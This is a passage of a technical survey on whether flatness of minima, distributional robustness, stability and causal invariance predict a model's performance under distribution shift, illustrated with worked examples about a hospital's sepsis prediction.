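Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, correct for more general changes of parameters. They use the Fisher information matrix $G$, which describes how strongly the model's predicted probabilities react to each change in the parameters, and define sharpness as

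$$S_R=\mathrm{tr}\big(G^{-1}H\big).$$

At a minimum of the loss, a smooth change of parameters that keeps the function the same multiplies $G$ and $H$ by the same matrices, which cancel in the trace. However, $G$ has an inverse only if every change in the parameters affects some prediction. This condition fails in many large networks and in the two-parameter example, where moving along the valley changes no prediction. In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues add a small constant to $G$ and keep only its diagonal, which they acknowledge makes the estimate only approximately invariant. They report that this estimate tracked accuracy better than the ordinary trace on two small image datasets, but none of these tests involved a distribution shift.

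#### The flattest minima

An alternative to correcting the measure is to compare each function at its flattest parameter setting. In the example, that setting is $(1,\,1)$, where the trace is 4, the lowest in the valley. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) use this idea to show that part of the original claim still holds for two-layer networks that fit all their training data, when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution and the labels depend on only a few directions in the inputs.

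Some of these networks fit the training data using the wrong directions and do badly on new data. Vardhan and colleagues prove that rescaling can't make them as flat as the flattest networks. With ReLU activations, their trace stays at least about $\sqrt n$ times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms, or 100 times for 10,000 training examples. If label noise is low and the network can represent the true relation closely enough, every network within a constant factor of the flattest has low risk under $P$.

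The theorem doesn't extend to shifted data, as a small addition to the example shows. Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal 1 in training, and the model predicts $a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2$. One minimum has $a_1=b_1=1$ and $a_2=b_2=0$, so it uses only $x_1$. Another uses only $x_2$, with $a_2=b_2=1$ and $a_1=b_1=0$. Both have a trace of 4, the lowest possible, and so do many mixtures of the two. If $x_2$ later stops agreeing with $x_1$, the models will make very different predictions, but they are equally flat, so flatness can't be used to choose between them.

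Which minimum is flattest can even depend on the units. If the hospital records $x_2$ in units twice as large, its value in training becomes 0.5. The flattest minimum now relies entirely on $x_2$ and has a trace of 2.

### Bounds on the risk under shift

Cha and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that flat minima do better on new domains. With training distributions $P_1,\dots,P_I$ and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that, with high probability,

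$$R_Q(\theta)\;<\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\gamma}L(\theta+\epsilon)\;+\;\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{TV}(P_i,Q)\;+\;\text{a term for sampling error}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, and the maximum is the quantity that SAM minimises. If two models have the same training loss, the bound is therefore lower for the flatter one.

The proof assumes that the correct label depends on the input in the same way in every domain. This excludes conditional shift, such as new diagnostic criteria for sepsis. (Cha and colleagues note that one could add a term for differences in labelling, but flatness would not reduce it.)

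The bound is also too large to be informative about real networks. The sampling term grows with the number of balls of radius $\gamma$ needed to cover the parameter space. For 23 million parameters and about 10,000 images, it is at least roughly $\sqrt{23{,}000{,}000/10{,}000}\approx48$ even if the space is only about three times as wide as $\gamma$, while the loss can't exceed 1. For a model trained on photographs and tested on sketches, the total variation distance is probably close to 1 as well, since hardly any image could be either.

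A bound this loose can hold without giving any reason to prefer one model to another. It also assigns different values to $(1,\,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, even though their actual risks are equal.

In *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024), Zou and colleagues connect sharpness to how much the loss varies between similar inputs. Roughly, they divide the inputs into regions and bound the risk under $Q$ by the training loss, the variation within regions and the difference in how much probability $P$ and $Q$ give each region. A new patient who resembles past patients then adds little to the bound. This helps with small covariate shifts, but a bound of this type still needs the label to depend on the inputs in much the same way under both distributions.

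### Averaging as a substitute for many models

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, doubt that flatness explains the success of weight averaging. They point out that flatness does not affect the distance between $P$ and $Q$, so the bound does not control the error on shifted data. Flatness also doesn't explain why averaging beats SAM, which minimises sharpness directly, or why adding SAM to averaging helps on data from $P$ but not on shifted data.

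Cha and colleagues compared networks by the average loss increase in 100 random directions, and those trained with SWAD were flatter than those trained with SAM in every comparison. So flatness could still account for SWAD's lead over SAM. But SAM targets the loss increase in the worst direction, and a network can be flat by one measure and sharp by the other.

Ramé and colleagues explain the gains in terms of ensembles, groups of models whose predictions one averages. When several sets of weights are close together, a network with the average weights makes nearly the same predictions as the ensemble. For squared error, the expected error of such a network with $M$ sets of weights is then about

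$$\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}M\,\text{covariance}.$$

Across many training runs with different random choices, the bias is the error of the average prediction, the variance measures how much the runs scatter around that average, and the covariance measures how much two runs deviate in the same direction. If the squared bias is 0.04, the variance 0.10 and the covariance 0.02, a single network has an expected error of 0.14. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks reduces the expected error to $0.04+0.005+0.019=0.064$. If all the runs make identical predictions, the covariance equals the variance and averaging does not reduce the error.

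The formula also predicts that averaging helps when a shift moves the inputs far from the training data, because little constrains a network's predictions there and the runs vary more. Ramé and colleagues study very wide networks whose training examples hardly influence one another, and prove that, under their assumptions, the variance grows with the maximum mean discrepancy between the training and test inputs.

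Under conditional shift, every training run learns the old relation between inputs and labels, so the bias is large and averaging doesn't reduce it. For example, if a hospital changes its definition of sepsis, an average of a hundred models trained on last year's records would still apply the old definition. Weight averaging's failure on the coloured digits from the invariant risk minimisation experiments confirms this.

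DiWA (diverse weight averaging) is meant to lower the covariance by averaging weights from separate training runs. All runs start from the same pretrained network but differ in learning rate, the order of the images and other settings. DiWA averages all the resulting weights or, in another version, ranks the networks by validation accuracy and adds each one only if it doesn't make the average worse. The shared start and moderate differences in settings are necessary, because the average could do worse than its members when the researchers used extreme settings or started from different classifiers.

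### Tests on new image domains

The main evidence comes from DomainBed, a benchmark with five collections of images from several domains each. One of them, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Researchers train a network on all the domains but one and test it on the one they left out, then repeat this for every domain. Cha and colleagues report the following averages over the five collections:

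| Training | Accuracy on unseen domains |
|---|---|
| ERM, as previously published | 63.3% |
| ERM, run by Cha and colleagues | 64.2% |
| SAM | 64.5% |
| SWA | 65.6% |
| SWAD | 66.9% |
| SAM with SWAD | 65.5% |

Part of SWAD's gain over the published ERM result comes from longer training. Cha and colleagues tripled the number of training steps on the largest dataset, which alone raised ERM's accuracy from 40.9% to 44.0%. SWAD beat their own ERM run by 2.7 points, while SAM beat it by only 0.3. SAM beat the published ERM result on four datasets but did worse on the fifth, which contains pictures from wildlife cameras, with 43.3% against 46.1%.

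SWAD also did better than the invariance methods and Group DRO. In previously published results, invariant risk minimisation averaged 61.6%, risk extrapolation 61.9% and Group DRO 60.7%. But those methods had the shorter training on the largest collection, which lowers their averages. On the other four collections, risk extrapolation scores about the same as ERM, and SWAD scores three points higher than both. Combining SWAD with CORAL, which matches feature statistics across domains, gave the best result in the study, 67.3%.

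To see whether any method that improves ordinary accuracy would have done as well, Cha and colleagues also held out images from the training domains of PACS:

| Training | Training domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.6% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 97.6% | 83.8% |
| SAM | 97.4% | 85.5% |
| SWA | 97.1% | 85.9% |
| SWAD | 97.7% | 87.1% |

CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another during training, improved accuracy on the training domains almost as much as SWAD did but reduced it on the unseen domain. So something about SWAD helps specifically under shift. That could be flatness or the reduction in variance that Ramé and colleagues describe.

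The failed combination of SAM and SWAD fits the variance explanation better. Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM makes the weights from different points in a training run too similar, so averaging them helps less.

DiWA supports the same explanation, though less strongly than its headline result suggests. Averaging 60 sets of weights gave 68.0%, 1.1 points more than SWAD. But those runs started from a classifier that the researchers had trained before changing the rest of the network, and this starting point also raised ERM by a point. When DiWA started from a random classifier, as SWAD does, it reached 67.1%, only 0.2 points more than SWAD, after 60 training runs instead of one. The more direct evidence comes from OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, where averages over separate runs gradually pulled ahead of averages along one run as the number of sets of weights grew.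 The gain was larger when the networks made different mistakes.

*Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defends the role of flatness. Its optimiser penalises both the largest loss increase and the largest gradient norm, and the paper reports that it finds flatter minima and gets better results on unseen domains than other optimisers. As with SAM, better results from training for flatness don't show that a developer could pick the better of two finished models by measuring their flatness.

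### Sharper networks that do better

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether flatness predicts generalisation. They computed scale-corrected sharpness for many networks, including image models trained from scratch and fine-tuned versions of CLIP and BERT. Sharpness didn't correlate well with accuracy. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped accuracy in some cases and hurt it in others. In several cases, sharper networks consistently had lower errors on shifted data.

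Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found a similar pattern in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained several kinds of network on standard image datasets, with and without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and SAM. Each comparison used the same random starting points. They measured sharpness with the Fisher–Rao norm, relative flatness and average loss increases.

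The regularised networks, including those trained with SAM, often lay in sharper minima than the unregularised ones. They also tended to be more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to corrupted images. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that a precise boundary between classes requires precise parameters. In a simple simulated task, moving the classes closer together made the minimum sharper even though the network still classified every new case correctly.

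Training loss may explain part of this result. Suppose a classifier has a single weight $w$ and the input is $x=1$, so that it gives the correct class a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. The curvature of its cross-entropy loss is $p(1-p)$, and the scale-corrected version is $w^2p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.43 at $p=0.9$ to 0.048 at $p=0.999$. A network that is overconfident about its training examples therefore looks flatter, even after the correction. Weight decay and augmentation reduce this overconfidence, so they should produce sharper minima by this measure.

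The direction of the relation also depended on which networks one compared. Flatter networks had smaller gaps between training and test performance among those trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM. A developer who pools the two kinds could easily mistake the effect of regularisation for an effect of sharpness.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that augmentation leads to flatter minima. They assume that augmentation can produce any image within some distance of the original. A network that fits all these images has a low loss around each original, and they show that its loss then also stays low when its parameters move slightly. They also derive a bound for shifted data that closely resembles the one for SWAD.

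Yoo and Yoon's flatness theorem compares the sharpest network that fits the augmented data with the sharpest one that fits the original data. It therefore doesn't show that augmentation makes the network found by training flatter, and it doesn't contradict the measurements of Mason-Williams and colleagues. The theory makes a testable prediction about which augmentations should work. On one image dataset, AugMix, which blends several altered versions of a picture, produced many images close to the originals, while two methods that change a picture's style produced almost none. Yoo and Yoon report that augmentations with many nearby images improved robustness more consistently across corruptions, adversarial changes and new domains. Flatness could be the reason, or it could be that nearby images resemble many of the corruptions in the tests.

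### Robustness certificates

A robustness certificate gives a radius within which no change to an input can raise the loss by more than a stated amount. Walter and colleagues derived one in 2026 from a simplified upper bound on relative flatness. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a counterexample with three training records. All three have $x=1$, but two are labelled 1 and one is labelled 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. Moving the input of one of the records labelled 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, which is over 210 times the rise of 0.000011 that the certificate's formula allows.

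The error comes from ignoring the slope of the loss on individual records. At a minimum, the average gradient over all records is zero, but individual records can have large gradients that cancel out. In the example, the two records labelled 1 pull the model one way and the third pulls it the other way. Opazo then tested five image networks on 2,048 pictures each by changing the networks' internal features in the worst direction. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' size, the loss in every case rose by more than the flatness formula allowed.

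Opazo also shows that correcting for the scale of layers isn't enough. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, so adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes no prediction. But it can make the simplified flatness bound arbitrarily large. Even fixing one class's weights at zero, a common convention, doubles the bound on average. Subtracting the mean weights across classes before measuring fixes this. For the certificate, Opazo keeps the slope of each record's loss and adds a curvature term that depends only on differences between the class weights. This bound held in all the tests, but it covers only changes to internal features. A guarantee for changes to the input also needs a limit on how much the features change when the input does.

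### Language-model post-training

Two recent papers apply flatness to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a language model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the correct ones. The model often comes to favour a few solutions it already finds easily and loses rare correct ones.

Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, add a SAM step every few updates to counter this. They show that the SAM correction can make the gap between common and rare correct answers grow more slowly, provided that its effect outweighs some terms that the approximation leaves out. They report that the model solves more mathematical problems at least once in 256 attempts, with about the same accuracy on a single attempt.

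*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) approximates the highest loss within a radius $\rho$ of $\theta$ by $L(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$. The method gives less weight to words the model is unsure about, to keep the gradient small. A three-billion-parameter model improved from 0.42 to 0.63 on a set of logic puzzles, and average accuracy on questions that required tools rose from 13.8% to 27.3%.

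These large gains are weak evidence about flatness. The gradient is zero at every minimum, so this approximation doesn't distinguish $(1,\,1)$ from $(10,\,0.1)$, and steadier training could produce the same improvement. The bound that Le and colleagues prove also covers only new samples from the training distribution. To get their training objective, they drop the terms that describe a distribution shift, which measure the difference between the model's own answers and ideal ones.

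## How the four properties are related

Flatness concerns changes to a model's parameters, while robustness, stability and invariance concern changes to the data. A theorem with mild conditions links robustness and stability. Other theorems show that, under strong assumptions, invariance implies robustness and flatness implies a narrow kind of robustness. The link between flatness and invariance is mostly an analogy.

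### Robustness and stability

Fix a model, a loss and a distance $d$. Write the worst-case risk as a function of the radius, and the stability as a function of the risk threshold:

$$V(\rho)=\sup\{R_Q : d(Q,P)\le\rho\},\qquad I(y)=\inf\{d(Q,P) : R_Q\ge y\}.$$

$V$ and $I$ are inverse functions, so if $V(\rho)=y$, then $I(y)=\rho$. The threshold $y$ must lie above the model's ordinary risk and below the highest value that $V$ reaches. The worst-case risk must also be finite, and the distance must be convex, as the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance are. Convexity means that a mixture of two distributions is no further from $P$ than the weighted average of their distances.

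The proof starts by showing that $V$ has no flat stretch below its maximum. Take one distribution within radius $\rho_1$ and another within radius $\rho_2$, and mix them with weights $t$ and $1-t$. The risk of the mixture is the weighted average of the two risks, and by convexity the mixture lies within radius $t\rho_1+(1-t)\rho_2$. Hence

$$V\big(t\rho_1+(1-t)\rho_2\big)\;\ge\;t\,V(\rho_1)+(1-t)\,V(\rho_2),$$

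so $V$ is concave, which means that its slope never increases. Once such a function levels off, it can't rise again, so $V$ rises strictly until it reaches its maximum. Two steps complete the proof:

1. At any radius smaller than $\rho$, the worst-case risk is below $y$, so no distribution that close to $P$ brings the risk up to $y$. Therefore $I(y)\ge\rho$.
2. At any radius larger than $\rho$, the worst-case risk is above $y$, so some distribution within that radius does bring it up to $y$. Therefore $I(y)\le\rho$.

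Model A from the earlier sections fits the theorem. Its worst-case risk is 0.35 at a KL radius of 0.51, and its stability at a threshold of 0.35 is 0.51. Its worst-case risk stops rising at 0.6, when the radius reaches $\ln 10\approx2.3$ and the shifted population consists entirely of the badly served tenth of people, so its stability is infinite at any threshold above 0.6.

Model B, with a loss of 0.2 on everyone, has no threshold that meets the conditions, because its ordinary risk is also its highest.

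#### Rankings that change

The theorem concerns one model at a time. The curves of two models can cross, and then the better model depends on the radius or threshold. Namkoong and colleagues give exact formulas for the stability of some common loss distributions, which make this easy to see. Suppose model C's errors follow a normal distribution with variance 1, so that its squared error has a mean of 1. Model D's squared error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.25. Then

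$$I_C(y)=\tfrac12\,(y-1-\ln y),\qquad I_D(y)=0.8y-1-\ln(0.8y).$$

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Worst-case risk at radius 0.1 | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| Worst-case risk at radius 0.5 | 3.15 | 2.95 |
| Stability at threshold 2 | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Stability at threshold 3 | 0.451 | 0.525 |

C is better for small shifts, but very large losses are more common under C than under D, so D is better for large shifts. The curves cross at a radius of about 0.245 and a risk of about 2.34. An evaluator who chose a radius of 0.1 would pick C, and one who chose a threshold of 3 would pick D. Their two measures contain the same information, but they would disagree about how large a shift to prepare for.

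### Invariance and robustness

Suppose that the label follows a linear causal equation,

$$Y=\beta^\top X+\varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ is zero for every input that is not a direct cause, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. An intervention sets the inputs to some values $x$ without affecting the noise. A linear predictor with weights $b$ then has the risk

$$\big((\beta-b)^\top x\big)^2+\sigma^2.$$

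If $b$ differs from $\beta$, some $x$ makes the squared term positive, and multiplying that $x$ by $k$ multiplies the term by $k^2$. So if interventions can be arbitrarily strong, every predictor except the causal one has infinite worst-case risk, while the causal predictor's risk is always $\sigma^2$.

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues prove a version of the result that doesn't need extreme input values. They assume that some subset $S$ of the inputs has the same relation to the label in every environment. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution that preserves this relation, whatever happens to the other inputs. The predictor that minimises the worst-case risk is then the mean of the label given the inputs in $S$.

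To see why, take any distribution $Q$ in the set. The set also contains a distribution $Q'$ with the same labels and the same inputs in $S$, but with the other inputs replaced by pure noise. Under $Q'$ the other inputs carry no information, so no predictor can do better than the mean of the label given the inputs in $S$. That predictor has the same risk under $Q'$ as under $Q$. Since this holds for every $Q$ in the set, every other predictor has a worst-case risk at least as high. The argument also works for nonlinear relations.

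The direct causes of the label form such a subset as long as the label's own mechanism does not change. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2020) therefore treats causal predictors as solutions to a worst-case problem. Meinshausen (2018) names the same point of view in the title *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*.

The hospital can test whether a relation stayed the same over its past years, but it can only assume that the relation will still hold next year. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption but doubt that anyone can prove a useful guarantee for unseen environments without one like it.

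#### Average performance

A predictor can have the lowest worst-case risk and still do worse than another predictor in most environments. In the earlier example with one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$, let $e=1$ and $X_2=\gamma Y+N(0,1)$, where $\gamma$ varies between environments. The predictor fitted at $\gamma=1$ gives both inputs a weight of 0.5. If $\gamma$ has mean 1 and variance $v$ across future environments, this predictor's average risk is $0.5+0.5v$. The causal predictor always has a risk of 1, so it does better on average only if $v$ exceeds 1.

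Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for pooled training data. If such coefficients vary around zero, the invariant predictor is never worse on average. If they vary around another value, it is guaranteed to be better only if they vary enough.

Their algorithm is less strict than the theorem. Among all subsets of inputs that pass an invariance test, it picks the most accurate, even if that subset includes an effect of the label. They tested it on yeast cells, predicting one gene's activity from that of other genes after a gene was deleted. In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and ordinary regression on the pooled data did well. In 269 others the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause, and the invariant subset led to fewer severe mistakes than pooled regression. On a dataset about schools the algorithm did no better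 than pooling, possibly because the environments differed too little.

#### Anchor regression

Most real shifts are neither zero nor arbitrarily strong. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a method for the range in between. It uses an anchor $A$, a variable such as the year or the hospital that affects the other variables but is not affected by them. Let $r=Y-X^\top b$ be the model's error, with all variables centred at zero. Anchor regression solves

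$$\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[r\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r\mid A])^2\big].$$

If the anchor is a hospital label, the first term measures how much errors vary within each hospital, and the second measures how far each hospital's average error is from zero. At $\gamma=1$ the two add up to the ordinary mean squared error. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution moves towards weights that give the same average error at every hospital.

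For linear causal models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst-case risk over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the same directions as the anchor's effects in the training data, and their squared size is up to $\gamma$ times as large. The penalty strength therefore also determines how large a shift the model guards against.

In their main example, the anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and an unrecorded variable $H$ affects both the input and the label:

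$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

$H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal weight on $X$ is 1, but ordinary regression gives 1.67 because $X$ also carries information about $H$. Anchor regression gives $1+2/(2+\gamma)$. If a new hospital replaces $A$ with a shift of size $t$, the risks are:

| Method (weight on $X$) | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=\sqrt5$ | $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
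| Ordinary regression (1.67) | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ (1.29) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Causal weight (1) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With $\gamma=5$, the guarantee covers shifts up to $\sqrt5\approx2.2$, and no other weight has a lower worst-case risk over that range. The causal weight is better for shifts above about 3.5.

The three also differ in stability, with $t$ as the size of the shift. At a threshold of 6, ordinary regression fails at a shift of 2.5 and anchor regression at 4.9, while the causal weight never fails. At a threshold of 4.5, the causal weight fails even without a shift, and anchor regression withstands the largest shift, up to 2.4.

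Bühlmann suggests choosing $\gamma$ based on the expected size of the shifts, or by leaving out one environment at a time and picking the value with the lowest worst-case error on the left-out environments. The second option assumes that the new environment differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from one another.

The guarantee has limits besides linearity. If past hospitals differed in their patients' potassium levels but not sodium levels, no value of $\gamma$ protects against a shift in sodium. The causal coefficients must also stay the same. If doctors start giving sicker patients a lower dose instead of a higher one, that reversal lies outside the set however large $\gamma$ is.

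The causal weight isn't always the invariant one either. Suppose the anchor affects the hidden variable instead, so that $H=A+\varepsilon_H$ and $X=H+\varepsilon_X$, with the same equation for $Y$. A new hospital that shifts $H$ by $t$ raises the risk of the causal weight to $5+4t^2$. A weight of 3 has a risk of 5 for every $t$, because $H$ cancels out of its errors. This agrees with Bühlmann's report that a model's errors have the same distribution under all shifts in the anchor's directions exactly when they are uncorrelated with the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise give a case in which the causal weight does worse than ordinary regression for every size of shift in a hidden variable.

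### Flatness and robustness

Sharpness and worst-case risk both come from maximising a loss. For sharpness, the records are fixed and the same parameter change applies to all of them, whereas for worst-case risk the parameters are fixed and each record's weight or position can change separately. In general the similarity is only an analogy, because models that make the same predictions can differ in sharpness, as the minima $(1,\,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ do.

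For some changes, however, there is an exact link. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and a shift changes every input from $x$ to $x+Ax$ for some fixed matrix $A$. Then

$$W(x+Ax)=Wx+WAx=(W+WA)x.$$

Changing the inputs by $A$ thus has the same effect as changing the weights by $WA$. Suppose a model gives two laboratory values the weights 2 and 1, and a new analyser reads the first value 5% too high. A patient with true values of 3 and 4 gets a score of $2\times3.15+4=10.3$. The old analyser would give the same score if the first weight were 2.1, since $2.1\times3+4=10.3$.

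*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) builds its theory on this identity. The identity can be extended for a model with a single linear score and weights $w$, where any weight change $u$ corresponds to the input change $A=w^\top u/\|w\|^2$ (with $w$ and $u$ as rows), whose size is $\|u\|/\|w\|$. The largest loss increase over all weight changes of length up to $\delta\|w\|$ therefore equals the largest increase over all input changes $A$ of size up to $\delta$. This shows why the size of a weight change should be judged relative to the size of the weights.

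For small random input changes, Petzka and colleagues prove that the average loss increase at a minimum is at most about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2m}\,\kappa,$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the layer's relative flatness. This requires that the correct label stay the same when the features change slightly. They tested the condition on simulated data by moving the classes closer together, with 100 datasets of 500 examples at each distance. The correlation between relative flatness and the gap between training loss and risk grew weaker, and it vanished when nearby cases often had different labels. These tests, and their bound on that gap, concern new data from $P$, not shifted data.

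The identity leaves out most of the shifts that a hospital has to consider:

- It holds the labels fixed, so it doesn't cover new diagnostic criteria or any other conditional shift.
- It keeps every record's weight the same, so it doesn't cover a rise in the share of elderly patients.
- It applies one matrix to all records, so it covers an analyser that reads 5% too high for everyone but not errors that differ from patient to patient in other ways.
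- In a deeper layer, $x$ stands for the features that reach that layer, and a simple change in the original inputs may change those features in a complicated way.

The use of a single matrix explains why the robustness certificate that Opazo analysed fails. If all three inputs in his counterexample fall from 1 to 0.99 together, the slopes cancel and the average loss rises by only about 0.000005. If each input instead moves by 0.01 in its own worst direction, the average loss rises by 0.0031, about 600 times as much. A Wasserstein ball allows such separate movements, so the worst-case risk over the ball can be high even at a flat minimum.

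In the image networks Opazo tested, the omitted slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term when features changed by 0.1%.

### Flatness and invariance

If features and labels have the same joint distribution in every environment, the loss as a function of the weights applied to those features is also the same in every environment, and so are its gradients and curvatures. Some training methods apply this in reverse, using matching gradients or curvatures as a sign of invariance.

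Ordinary training averages the gradients from all environments. If the gradients for one parameter are $-2$ and $+1$ in two environments, the average is $-0.5$, so training increases the parameter, although this raises the loss in the second environment. The method in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo et al., 2020) sets a gradient component to zero when too few environments agree on its sign. Gradients of $-2$ and $-1$ have the same sign, so the parameter would change as usual.

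When all environments share a minimum, the average gradient in each environment is zero there, but the curvatures may still differ. With curvatures of 0.2 and 1.8, moving a parameter by 1 raises the loss by 0.1 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. The pooled loss has a curvature of 1, so this minimum is flatter than one where the curvatures match perfectly at 10. Flatness depends on the average curvature, not on how much the curvatures differ between environments, so a minimum can easily be flat without matching curvatures, or the reverse.

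Fishr penalises differences between environments in the variance of individual records' gradients. For cross-entropy loss, this variance equals the curvature when the model's predicted probabilities are correct. Suppose a model with one parameter gives every patient an 80% chance of sepsis. The curvature is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. If 80% of patients do have sepsis, the variance is also 0.16. If only 60% have it, the variance is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, but the curvature is still 0.16 because it doesn't depend on the labels. So a changed relation can alter the gradient variance without altering the curvature.

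The variance can also miss a change. If only 20% of patients have sepsis, the variance is again 0.16, and the change shows only in the average gradient, which has gone from 0 to 0.6.

Matching derivatives across environments can also penalise a stable relation. In the $X_1$–$X_2$ example, the predictor $\hat Y=X_1$ is correct on average in every environment. But as $e$ goes from 1 to 2, the curvature for its weight rises from 2 to 8 and the variance of its gradients from 4 to 64, because both the input and the noise vary more. A strong matching penalty could therefore push a model away from using $X_1$, the cause of $Y$. Matching derivatives follow from a very strict form of invariance, in which even the features have the same distribution in every environment, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable relation between features and label.

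### Cases where the properties separate

| Has | Lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Flatness | The minimum $(10,\,0.1)$ makes the same predictions as $(1,\,1)$, but its Hessian trace is 200 instead of 4 |
| Flatness | Robustness | With three records at $x=1$, the loss barely rises when all inputs move together but rises about 600 times as much when each moves separately |
| Flatness | Invariance | A model that uses only $x_2$ has the lowest possible trace, although the relation of $x_2$ to the label may change |
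| Invariance (equal risks) | Robustness | $\hat Y=X_2$ has a risk of 1 in both training environments and 9 after $X_2$ reverses |
| Invariance (same errors under every shift in $X$) | Stability at a threshold of 4.5 | The causal weight in the anchor example has a risk of 5 even without a shift |
| Stability at a threshold of 6 | Invariance | Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ withstands shifts up to 4.9, but its risk rises with every increase in the shift |

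## What training data cannot settle

In the example with one cause and one effect, the predictor $\hat Y=X_2$ has a risk of 9 at $e=1$ if $X_2$ reverses after training, while the causal predictor $\hat Y=X_1$ has a risk of 1. If $X_2$ doesn't reverse and $e$ rises to 2, the risks are 1 and 4, and $\hat Y=X_2$ is the better choice. The training data are the same either way. This difficulty affects every intrinsic property:

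1. Two possible worlds can share a training distribution but have different test distributions, and a model can have a different risk in each.
2. Anyone who computes a measure from the model and its training data alone gets the same value in both worlds.
3. One value can't equal two different risks.

So no such measure can by itself determine a model's risk on shifted data. Labelled environments don't change this, because the two worlds can share all of them too.

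### Two pairs of worlds

Suppose a fifth of the hospital's patients have high blood lactate. In past years, 80% of these patients had sepsis, compared with 5% of the others. One model flags every patient with high lactate, and another flags nobody. Next year the hospital either keeps its diagnostic criteria or adopts new ones, under which only 30% of patients with high lactate count as having sepsis.

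| | Past years | Next year, old criteria | Next year, new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among patients with high lactate | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Sepsis among other patients | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate if the model flags high lactate | 8% | 8% | 18% |
| Error rate if the model flags nobody | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The model that performs better in one world performs worse in the other. An intrinsic measure has to rank the two models the same way in both worlds, so it can't reliably rank them.

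In a second pair of worlds, the criteria stay the same. Suppose the hospital opens a children's ward in January, children make up 10% of next year's patients, and the past records contain no children. The model applies its lactate rule to them too. The overall error rate is 8.2% if the rule is wrong for 10% of children, and 13.2% if it is wrong for 60%. Nothing has changed for adults in either world, so the two differ only outside the support of the training distribution.

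A worst-case risk can still be a valid upper limit in both worlds of a pair. Under the new criteria, next year's data would have a KL divergence of about 0.117 from the past data. Over a KL ball of that radius, the lactate model's worst-case error rate is 24%, which is above its error rates of 8% and 18% in the two worlds. With a radius of 0.03, the limit would be 15%, and the 18% error rate under the new criteria would exceed it. The hospital could also assign probabilities to the worlds. If it gives the new criteria a 10% chance, the model's expected error rate is 9%. But the hospital can't get the right radius or the 10% from its past records. Yu and colleagues also stress that work on OOD generalisation has to assume something about the type and degree of the shift.

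### What unlabelled data add

By the second week of January the hospital has new patients but few confirmed diagnoses. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note that labelled training data and unlabelled test data like the hospital's are not enough to find the best predictor without further assumptions, a result they credit to Ben-David and colleagues (2010), among others. Their theorem concerns the seemingly easier task of measuring an existing classifier's accuracy.

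Suppose someone knows the training distribution $P$ exactly and also knows $Q(x)$, the distribution of the new inputs. By the theorem, they can work out the accuracy of every classifier under $Q$ if and only if their assumptions about the shift leave just one possible $Q(y\mid x)$. If only one is possible, it determines $Q$ together with $Q(x)$, and so determines every classifier's accuracy. If two versions remain possible, a classifier that predicts sepsis exactly where the first version gives it a higher probability than the second is more accurate under the first version, so the available information doesn't determine its accuracy. When the two versions come from the old and new criteria, this classifier is the model that flags high lactate.

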